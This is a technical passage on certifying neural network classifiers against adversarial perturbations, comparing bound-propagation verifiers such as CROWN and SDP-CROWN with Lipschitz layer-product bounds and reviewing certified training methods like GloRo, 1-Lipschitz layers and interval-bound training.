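Exact verification is NP-complete, so a fast method that always finds the true minimum margin is very unlikely to exist. Even approximation is hard for the ℓ1 norm. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. Since ln n eventually exceeds any fixed number, this rules out a guarantee of always certifying a fixed fraction of the true radius, such as half or a tenth.

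Weng and colleagues started their proof from set cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of given sets that together contain every item on a list. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate, and Weng and colleagues showed how to turn it into a question about a ReLU network's robustness. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, they also ruled out some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time.

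Every polynomial-time method for ℓ1 perturbations must therefore be loose on some networks, whether it uses Lipschitz constants, linear relaxation or semidefinite programming. Branch and bound avoids this limit only because its running time can grow exponentially. The theorem covers only the worst case under the ℓ1 norm, so it doesn't show how loose any method is on a typical trained network.

More computation doesn't always give a tighter bound. Within one family of methods, it can guarantee a bound that is at least as tight. α-CROWN can start from CROWN's slopes and keep the best bound it finds, and LipSDP, solved for the whole network, is never looser than the layer product. There is no such guarantee between the two families, because a slower method may reduce a source of looseness that hardly matters for the network in question, as α-CROWN does on the 100-input network.

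## What happens when both methods are run on the same networks?

Researchers have run both methods on the same networks and test images because no theorem establishes which will be tighter on a given network. On ordinarily trained networks, CROWN usually certifies larger radii, many times larger under the ℓ∞ norm but sometimes only a few per cent larger under the ℓ2 norm. On the nine Lipschitz-regularised networks tested under the ℓ2 norm, the layer-product bound certifies more images than α-CROWN on all nine and more than β-CROWN on eight. SDP-CROWN, the CROWN variant designed for ℓ2 balls, certifies more images than the layer-product bound on all nine.

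### Ordinarily trained networks in 2018

The papers that introduced Fast-Lin and CROWN contain the first of these comparisons. Weng and colleagues tested dense networks with two to seven layers (counting the output layer) and 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, trained to classify either CIFAR-10 images or the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they picked a rival class at random and computed the largest radius within which each method could prove that no perturbation moves the image into that class. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on the same networks, images and rival classes. For the layer product, both groups measured each layer in the attacker's own norm, so no conversion from ℓ2 loosens the ℓ∞ figures.

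The table gives average certified radii. The last column is the average size of the smallest perturbation an attack found, which is an upper limit on the true radius.

| Network | Norm | Layer product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0026 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00007 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.148 |
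| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00000 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00000 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.022 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | ℓ2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | ℓ2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 2.04 |
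| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | ℓ2 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.077 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | ℓ2 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.97 |

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the layer product certifies radii too small to be useful on networks with more than two layers. On the three-layer network its average radius is 0.00007, while Fast-Lin certifies a radius over 300 times as large in about a second per image. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the layer product's average radius rounds to zero at five decimal places.

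The ℓ2 results are much closer on MNIST. Fast-Lin's radius is 1.6 times the layer product's on the two-layer network and only 7% larger on the four-layer one. The gap widens again on CIFAR-10, where CROWN's radius is 5 to about 260 times the layer product's.

The comparison also depends on the rival class. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the runner-up class and with the class the network considers least likely. On the four-layer MNIST network under ℓ2, moving from the runner-up to the least likely class raises the layer product's average radius from 0.11 to 0.24, but CROWN's only from 0.20 to 0.25. For the least likely class, the layer product also beats Fast-Lin, which reaches 0.21. The layer product's radius grows in proportion to the margin, while CROWN's bound loosens as the ball grows, so CROWN gains less from a larger margin.

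Fast-Lip, the local Lipschitz method, does badly on deep networks. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN certifies an ℓ∞ radius about 20 times as large as Fast-Lip's, with slightly less computation. On two of the six networks, Fast-Lip certifies a smaller ℓ2 radius than the layer product does. In those two cases, taking the worst case for each entry of the gradient seems to loosen the bound more than using a local constant tightens it. Fast-Lip's one clear success is under the ℓ1 norm, where it certifies a radius of 5.10 on the two-layer network and CROWN certifies 4.18.

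Both groups measured their times on a single CPU core. CROWN took about 0.1 to 73 seconds per image, depending on the network. Its radii were up to 28% larger than Fast-Lin's. It usually took less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but up to 2.3 times as long on the four-layer MNIST network. Neither group gives a time for the layer product.

Weng and colleagues measured how much of the remaining gap to the attack comes from loose bounds, using toy networks with 20 neurons per layer, where Reluplex can find the exact ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the two-layer network, the exact average was 0.078, while the attack found 0.081 and Fast-Lin certified 0.031. On the three-layer network, the figures were 0.068, 0.081 and 0.023. Most of the gap on these networks therefore came from loose bounds, and the same is probably true of the larger networks, where CROWN's radii are roughly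 3 to 16 times smaller than the attack's.

Solving linear programs tightened the bounds only a little. On the two-layer network with 1,024 neurons, an LP-based method raised the average ℓ2 radius from Fast-Lin's 0.63 to 0.75, but took 195 seconds per image instead of 0.13. It was infeasible for the networks with four or more layers.

These are average radii against a single rival class, so we can't tell from them how many images each method would certify at a useful radius. The networks are also all dense, while most image classifiers are convolutional.

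### Five networks without Lipschitz regularisation

More recent experiments use convolutional networks and count the images certified against ℓ2 attacks at a fixed radius. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues tested nine Lipschitz-regularised networks, using the first 200 test images for each. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues reran most of the methods on those nine and added five unregularised networks from earlier papers. The percentages in the later study are all multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with 200 images per network.

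Judging by their names, two of the five unregularised networks were trained normally and three were trained adversarially, on inputs that an attack had already perturbed. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent. "Affine" is affine-image SDP-CROWN, and "BaB" means that branch and bound follows.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Layer product | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine | Affine + BaB | PGD upper bound |
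|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 0 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Adv | 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Adv4 | 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The layer product certifies nothing on any of these networks. Its constants run from 325 to 1,132, and the margin required for a certificate is very roughly the constant times the radius, or about 10 for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network and about 170 for the normally trained MNIST one.

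α-CROWN is slower and tighter than the layer product, but the extra tightness certifies few additional images here. It certifies at most 5% of the images, and on the adversarially trained MNIST network both methods certify none. β-CROWN certifies up to 29.5%, and BICCOS, which adds cutting planes, certifies exactly one percentage point more than β-CROWN on each network.

These failures come mostly from loose bounds, since the images are usually robust. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN certifies 2.5% of images, while affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound certifies 96.5%, two percentage points below the PGD upper bound. On the other four networks, even the best method leaves between 11% and 14.5% of images undecided.

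The original SDP-CROWN's results fall in between, and on one CIFAR-10 network it certifies less than β-CROWN. To see which features of the new method tighten the bound, Chiu and colleagues added them one at a time and averaged the margin bound over 20 images and nine rival classes. On unregularised networks, choosing the slopes freely, keeping the tilted shape and optimising the scaling each tightened the average bound further. On regularised networks, the variants gave almost the same bound.

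### Nine Lipschitz-regularised networks

For the other nine networks, Chiu and colleagues kept architectures from earlier papers but retrained the weights. They first trained each network normally, then trained a second network from random weights to reproduce the first one's outputs while keeping its own spectral norms small. They aimed for a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the resulting layer products range from 0.79 to 5.13. The figures below are percentages from the 2026 experiments.

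| Network | ℓ2 radius | Layer product | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine | Affine + BaB | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 29 | 1.5 | 39 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 77.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 | 55.5 |
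| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 33 | 0 | 3 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 45 | 45.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 33 | 6 | 18 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

The layer product now beats α-CROWN in every comparison, often by a wide margin. On MNIST ConvLarge, it certifies 77% of the images, while α-CROWN and β-CROWN certify none.

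A better search for slopes would not let α-CROWN match the layer product. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues also ran LP-All, a linear-programming verifier whose bounds no choice of slopes can beat. On MNIST ConvSmall, LP-All took 0.6 hours per image and certified 10% of the images, while the layer product certified 77.5%. On CNN-C it certified 24.5%, the same as α-CROWN. The convex relaxation barrier therefore limits these verifiers to certifying far fewer images than the layer product does on these networks.

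The exception is the MNIST MLP, a dense network where β-CROWN certifies 39% of images and the layer product 29%. This network has only 200 ReLU neurons, so branch and bound can get through enough cases to certify more images. On CNN-C, which has about 2,600, the layer product leads by just two images. With more neurons, β-CROWN generally falls behind. It certifies 3% on CNN-B (about 12,800 ReLUs) and 6% on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge (about 62,000). The pattern is only rough, because ConvDeep has more ReLUs than MNIST ConvSmall, yet β-CROWN certifies a larger share of its images.

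SDP-CROWN restores the usual ranking, since both versions certify more than the layer product on every network. But both also rely on the layer product, which on these networks supplies the ball around each layer's pre-activations. Chiu and colleagues report that this ball is nearly tight here. The newer version's extra 2 to 11.5 points therefore come mainly from choosing the slopes freely.

With branch and bound added, the newer version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, comes within two points of the PGD upper bound on all nine networks. On MNIST ConvSmall the two figures match, so exactly 84.5% of the 200 images are correctly classified and robust. Because the figures are near-exact, we can also use them to measure what the layer product misses. Of the images that affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound proves robust, the layer product certifies 93% on MNIST ConvLarge but only 57% on CNN-B.

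Estimating the global constant more tightly with LipSDP, a semidefinite method, hardly narrowed that gap. Chiu and colleagues ran LipSDP on blocks of two layers for six of the nine networks, and it never certified more than one extra image out of 200, after up to 1.9 hours of computation. Solving the whole network at once was feasible for three networks. It added 1.5 points on the MNIST MLP in about a minute, 1 point on MNIST ConvSmall in 0.9 hours, and 2 points on CNN-C in an hour. LipSDP isn't exact either, so the true Lipschitz constant might certify more images, but there's little sign that further work on the global constant would be worthwhile.

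In 2025 a full semidefinite verifier called BM-Full certified 53% of the images on the MNIST MLP, which is more than the 50.5% upper bound reported in 2026 for the same network and radius. BM-Full took 0.3 hours per image, and the PGD upper bound in 2025 was 54%. If the weights and images were the same in both years, the later attack broke at least five images that BM-Full had certified, so BM-Full's numerical solver must have reported some false proofs. A small change in the set-up could also explain the discrepancy. Either way, I wouldn't treat 53% as an established certified accuracy.

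We can also separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because MNIST ConvSmall has the same layers as the two unregularised MNIST networks, and CNN-A has the same layers as the three unregularised CIFAR-10 ones. The layer product certifies 77.5% with regularisation and 0% without it in the MNIST group, and 39% and 0% in the CIFAR-10 group. Differences in radius can't explain the drop, because three of the five unregularised networks were tested at a smaller radius than their regularised counterpart. β-CROWN's results show no consistent change. It certifies 20% on CNN-A and between 12.5% and 24% on the other three CIFAR-10 networks. The ranking reverses mainly because regularisation makes the layer product useful, and much less because it harms CROWN.

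### The ranking at other radii

Certified accuracy at one radius does not show how the margin bounds change with the radius, so in 2025 Chiu and colleagues also plotted the average bound against the radius for three of the regularised networks, using ten images and nine rival classes for each. The layer product's average was higher than α-CROWN's on all three, and SDP-CROWN's was higher still. α-CROWN's bound fell fastest on the large CIFAR-10 network.

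Chiu and colleagues plotted similar curves in 2026 for their new method, the original SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN. The methods were fairly close at small radii, but α-CROWN and the original SDP-CROWN fell much faster than the new method as the ball grew. This agrees with the hand-worked examples, where CROWN was exact until neurons became unstable and then deteriorated quickly. The size of any gap therefore depends partly on the chosen radius, and a table at a smaller radius would make α-CROWN look better.

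An average bound can be misleading because a few images with very negative bounds can pull it below zero even when the method certifies most of the others.

### What the running times measure

The table gives times in seconds from the 2026 experiments. The layer-product column is the total for the network, and the other columns are averages per image.

| Network | Layer product, once | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine | Affine + BaB |
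|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 0.02 | 1.4 | 49 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 1.0 | 8.2 | 150 | 33 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 0.2 | 2.2 | 97 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 1.2 | 11 | 139 | 39 | 7.7 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, normal (unregularised) | 0.36 | 2.3 | 105 | 7.4 | 21 | 40 |

All the times in the 2026 paper are captioned as averages, but the layer-product times for the nine regularised networks are probably one-off totals carried over from the 2025 paper, since the figures are identical despite different hardware. For 200 images on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the per-image averages add up to about 26 minutes for affine-image SDP-CROWN and nearly eight hours for β-CROWN.

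β-CROWN's times mostly reflect the time limit. In 2025 the limit was 300 seconds per image on a single V100 graphics card. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge β-CROWN averaged 289 seconds and certified 5% of the images. In 2026 the limit was 150 seconds on a server with four newer RTX 4090 cards, and it averaged 139 seconds and certified 6%.

The shorter time limit probably had little effect on how many images β-CROWN certified. α-CROWN's time on the same network fell from 47 to 11 seconds between the two studies. If β-CROWN sped up by a similar factor, it did about twice as much work per image in 2026 but certified only two more images. On the MNIST MLP, its certified accuracy rose from 36% to 39%, so extra work may help more on small networks.

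Some of the differences in running time must also come from the software. Affine-image SDP-CROWN optimises more variables than α-CROWN, yet it ran faster on both ConvLarge networks. Different numbers of optimisation steps or more efficient code could explain this. I'd trust the large ratios in the table, such as seconds against minutes, and ignore factors of two or three.

On the regularised networks, the newest method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, is both faster and tighter than β-CROWN. It is tighter but slower than the layer product, and adding branch and bound makes it tighter and slower still. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, it certifies 38 more of the 200 images than the layer product does, and adding branch and bound certifies another eight but takes about twice as long.

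### Choices that affect the comparison

The same researchers developed many of the methods and ran most of the tests. Huan Zhang led the original CROWN paper and co-authored the Fast-Lin, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and both SDP-CROWN papers. SDP-CROWN's developers chose the networks and radii, so we should be somewhat cautious about how far it beats everything else. The finding that a simple Lipschitz bound beats α-CROWN and β-CROWN is less of a worry, because the same group had spent years developing those two methods. Still, that finding also helps to motivate SDP-CROWN, so the group had some reason to pick a setting that would produce it.

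Retraining was the most important choice. Chiu and colleagues say they regularised the nine networks to make both the ℓ2 robustness and the comparison meaningful. This is reasonable, but it favours the layer product, which certified nothing on the unregularised networks. It also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images, with MNIST ConvSmall getting 87.5% right, compared with 98.5% for the two unregularised networks with the same layers. A method's certified accuracy on a regularised network therefore doesn't show what it would certify on an unregularised one.

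Chiu and colleagues used a fair version of the Lipschitz bound, the tighter form with a separate constant for each pair of classes.

Neither of these studies includes plain CROWN. α-CROWN optimises CROWN's slopes, so plain CROWN would presumably certify no more images than α-CROWN, which certifies at most 24.5% on the regularised networks and 5% on the others. Plain CROWN would also be faster because it skips the optimisation. The only direct comparison here between plain CROWN and the layer product is from 2018, on dense networks without regularisation.

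With 200 images, small differences between methods could be due to chance. The 2026 paper gives no error bars, but the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for a method that certifies about half the images. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than this suggests because the methods share the same images. Even so, a new sample could easily reverse the two-image gap between the layer product and β-CROWN on CNN-C, though not the 77-point gap on MNIST ConvLarge.

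The certified accuracies from 2025 and 2026 are all for ℓ2 perturbations. The ℓ∞ radii from 2018 come from networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, so none of these experiments compares both methods on a Lipschitz-regularised network under ℓ∞ perturbations. The reversal might not hold there, because an ℓ∞ ball is already a box and CROWN loses nothing by treating it as one.

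## How does training change the comparison?

Whoever trains a network can choose weights that make a particular bound tight, whereas a verifier has to work with the weights it is given. For example, if a one-input network has margin ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 5), the layer-product bound certifies a radius of only 0.07 at x = 1, mainly because the slope rises to 11 beyond x = 5. The simpler margin x gives the same prediction for every positive x, and its slope is 1 everywhere, so a Lipschitz bound certifies the full radius of 1 at that point.

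Certified training searches for weights like these. It moves computation from verification to training and usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### Training against a global constant

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* introduced GloRo networks, which have an extra output that has the highest score whenever the Lipschitz bound fails to certify the prediction at a chosen radius. No training image is labelled with this extra class, so an image counts as an error unless the network both classifies it correctly and certifies it. Gradient descent can reduce the error by widening the margins or by lowering the layers' spectral norms.

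Each training step needs new spectral norms, but power iteration can continue from the previous step's vectors, so a few rounds are enough. The estimates may be slightly too low, which does no harm during training, but an error in the final certifier can produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

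A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can certify as many images as local constants can, if training finds a suitable function. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that if local Lipschitz constants certify every image in a finite set at radius r, then some other function makes the same predictions on that set and can be certified on all of it with one global constant.

In the proof for two classes, two images with different predictions must be more than 2r apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within r of both and have to receive both predictions. If every point of the input space takes the prediction of its nearest image in the set, each image is more than r from the boundary where the prediction changes. The signed distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so using it as the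 score certifies every image at radius r.

The theorem doesn't show whether training can find such a function, and the layer-product bound might be loose on a network that represents it. GloRo's developers therefore measured how close their trained networks came, using optimisation to search for steep slopes, first anywhere in the input space and then within the ball around each test image.

| GloRo network | Layer-product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope near a test image |
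|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The local slopes are between 6% and 35% of the bound. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the bound was over ten million and the average local slope was 96, less than 0.001% of the bound. Compared with ordinary training, this training removes most of the looseness, but not all. The search may have missed steeper slopes, in which case the bounds are tighter than these ratios suggest. On CIFAR-10, replacing the bound with the steepest slope found anywhere would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%.

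On CIFAR-10, a GloRo network took about an hour and a half to train (800 passes through the training data at 6.9 seconds each), while an ordinary network took under four minutes. The older method, training against Wong and Kolter's linear bounds, which are the same as Fast-Lin's, took over eight hours at 517 seconds per pass, though on a different graphics card. The resulting network had lower clean and certified accuracy than the GloRo network.

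### Layers with a constant of 1

A stricter approach is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product of the layers' constants stays at most 1 throughout training. Designers usually choose orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Because these matrices stretch no direction more than another, misalignment between consecutive matrices does not loosen the product bound.

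The difficulty is that an ordinary gradient step on an orthogonal matrix gives a matrix that is no longer orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, get around this by computing the weights from another matrix V, which gradient descent can change freely. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer uses

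W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V has linearly independent columns. This W is a reflection. It reverses any vector built from the columns of V and leaves any vector at right angles to them unchanged, so it never changes a length.

For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged. If a gradient step changes V to (1, 3), W becomes a different reflection, which is again exactly orthogonal. After training, one can compute W once and store it.

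Convolutions need an extra step because their full matrices are enormous. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. The BRO layer applies the formula to each of these matrices and transforms the result back. The layer still needs both transforms when the trained network runs.

The activation function matters too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards part of the signal. For example, if a network maps x to (x, −x)/√2, applies ReLU, and then takes the dot product with (1, 1)/√2, the output is only |x|/2, even though both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs, preserves their length. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, up to order, and a final row of length 1 can recover |x| exactly. GloRo and most 1-Lipschitz networks use MinMax or a close relative.

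### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins too small to certify a useful radius, so the loss function has to reward larger ones. Large margins alone do not guarantee robustness, however. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinarily trained ResNet-56 classifies with a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 changes the prediction. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

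For a 1-Lipschitz network, the simple certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin above √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. A hinge loss penalises any shortfall from this target. Tsuzuku and colleagues' method is smoother and in effect subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. A later version adds a second setting, the temperature, which controls how long the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

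Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the reward for images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target, so that training focuses on the others.

### What 1-Lipschitz training costs

Published results for different 1-Lipschitz layers are hard to compare, because researchers train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven types of layer with the same architecture, loss and training time. They tried four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned each with 16 random choices of settings. The table gives CIFAR-10 results after 24 hours of training on one A100 graphics card, using the size with the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

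| Layer | Training time per pass, against an ordinary convolution | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | about 3 times as long | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| CPL | slightly longer | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| LOT | much longer | 76.6 | 64.6 |
| SLL | similar when small, longer when large | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| AOL | similar when small, longer when large | 73.7 | 61.5 |
| BCOP | much longer | 74.6 | 61.5 |
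| Cayley | much longer | 74.2 | 61.1 |

The choice of layer changes certified accuracy by about five points but can make training take several times as much computation. For most of these layers, the computation needed to enforce the constraint grows with the cube of the number of channels. For LOT and Cayley it also grows with the size of the image, and the largest LOT network did not fit in 80 gigabytes of memory. The medium-sized networks usually did best, because the largest ones completed too few training passes in 24 hours. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it is nearly as accurate as SOC and needs much less computation.

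More training data also raises certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. Some researchers therefore add images generated by diffusion models, which in some cases has raised certified accuracy by up to 8%.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed much of the computation needed to enforce the constraint. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, while LipNeXt networks have one to two billion. LipNeXt updates each orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by a small rotation, rather than computing it from a second matrix. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A, which is slow to compute, so LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 for the smallest updates and adds more terms for larger ones. Each approximation leaves a tiny error, so once per pass through the data LipNeXt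 replaces every such matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, up to a change of sign, so LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

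LipNeXt reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, certified accuracy rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest sizes. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 depends on rounding throughout the process.

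### Training with interval bounds

Certified training for the ℓ∞ norm mostly uses interval arithmetic or linear relaxation, because multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound for that norm. The training program computes a lower bound on every margin over the perturbation ball and applies the usual loss to those bounds instead of the true margins. It starts with a radius of zero and increases the radius gradually, because interval bounds on an untrained network are so loose that training can diverge.

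CROWN-IBP makes early training more stable by starting with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound and gradually shifting to plain interval bounds. For small radii, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept the CROWN-IBP bound throughout. On a large MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, their method reached 93.0% certified accuracy, compared with the 91.8% reported for interval training.

Interval training reverses the usual ranking of verifiers. The next table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues obtained with three bounds on four-layer interval-trained networks.

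| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 92.6 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.7 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

CROWN can be both slower and looser than interval arithmetic, even under the ℓ∞ norm, where representing the allowed inputs as a box adds no looseness. The likely cause is CROWN's usual rule for choosing the lines that bound each activation from below, which also loosened CROWN-IBP in Lyu and colleagues' tests. These results are therefore evidence against that rule rather than the whole CROWN family.

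### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training against a tighter bound can produce a worse network, even though a tighter bound certifies more images on a given network. They trained the same convolutional architectures with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified images against radius, so a higher number means a tighter bound.

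| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

Here hBox is a backward pass that bounds each unstable ReLU between two constants, and CROWN-IBP means training with the CROWN-IBP bound alone, without gradually shifting to interval bounds. The loosest relaxation gave the best network on both datasets. In a wider set of tests, CROWN-IBP beat interval arithmetic once, by 0.7 points on a dense network that classifies pictures of clothing.

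Jovanović and colleagues proved that the best network certifiable with a strictly tighter relaxation is at least as good as the best one certifiable with a looser relaxation, so a perfect optimiser would not have this problem. They conclude that the problem must come from how gradient descent searches, and they point to two properties of the bounds.

One problem with training on CROWN's bounds is that they can jump as the weights change. Take the lower bound on ReLU(z) + 1, where z ranges over [w − 1, w + 1] and w is a trainable weight. For w slightly below zero, CROWN's rule picks a lower line with slope 0, and the bound is 1. For w slightly above zero, it picks slope 1, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it, so a training step can lead to a much worse bound. Interval arithmetic and Fast-Lin have no such jumps.

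The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, the interval bound is piecewise linear. CROWN's and Fast-Lin's bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth, because each chord's slope is a fraction that depends on earlier bounds. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

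This explanation fits the table, since only interval arithmetic is both continuous and insensitive. But the five relaxations differ in several ways, so the table can't show how much each property matters. A more controlled experiment loosened interval arithmetic. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount. Others widened the intervals by varying amounts, never more than that, which made them tighter than the first version but introduced jumps. At one setting, the continuous version certified 73.4% of the MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified 78.3%, and one with very many certified 11.3%, no better than always predicting the same digit. Tightness and continuity therefore both affect training, and a few jumps can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

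Zhang and colleagues had earlier suggested another cause, that linear relaxations over-regularise the network. In one of their experiments, Wong and Kolter's bounds kept the weights small as the radius grew, while CROWN-IBP training let them increase. Both explanations could be right. Something similar happens with Lipschitz bounds, where GloRo networks certified more images than networks trained with tighter local constants.

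### Corners in the decision boundary

Even an exact global Lipschitz constant can leave robust inputs uncertified. On the toy network whose margin is max(x₁, x₂) − 1, the exact constant certified a radius of 1 at (2, 2), although the true radius is √2. The two radii differ because the decision boundary has a corner at (1, 1).

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) showed that this is a general problem. The points at a fixed distance from a corner form a smooth arc, but the points where a piecewise-linear margin has a fixed value form straight segments. A Lipschitz certificate has to use the segments, so it misses the robust points between them and the arc. ReLU and MinMax networks have this limitation because both are piecewise linear.

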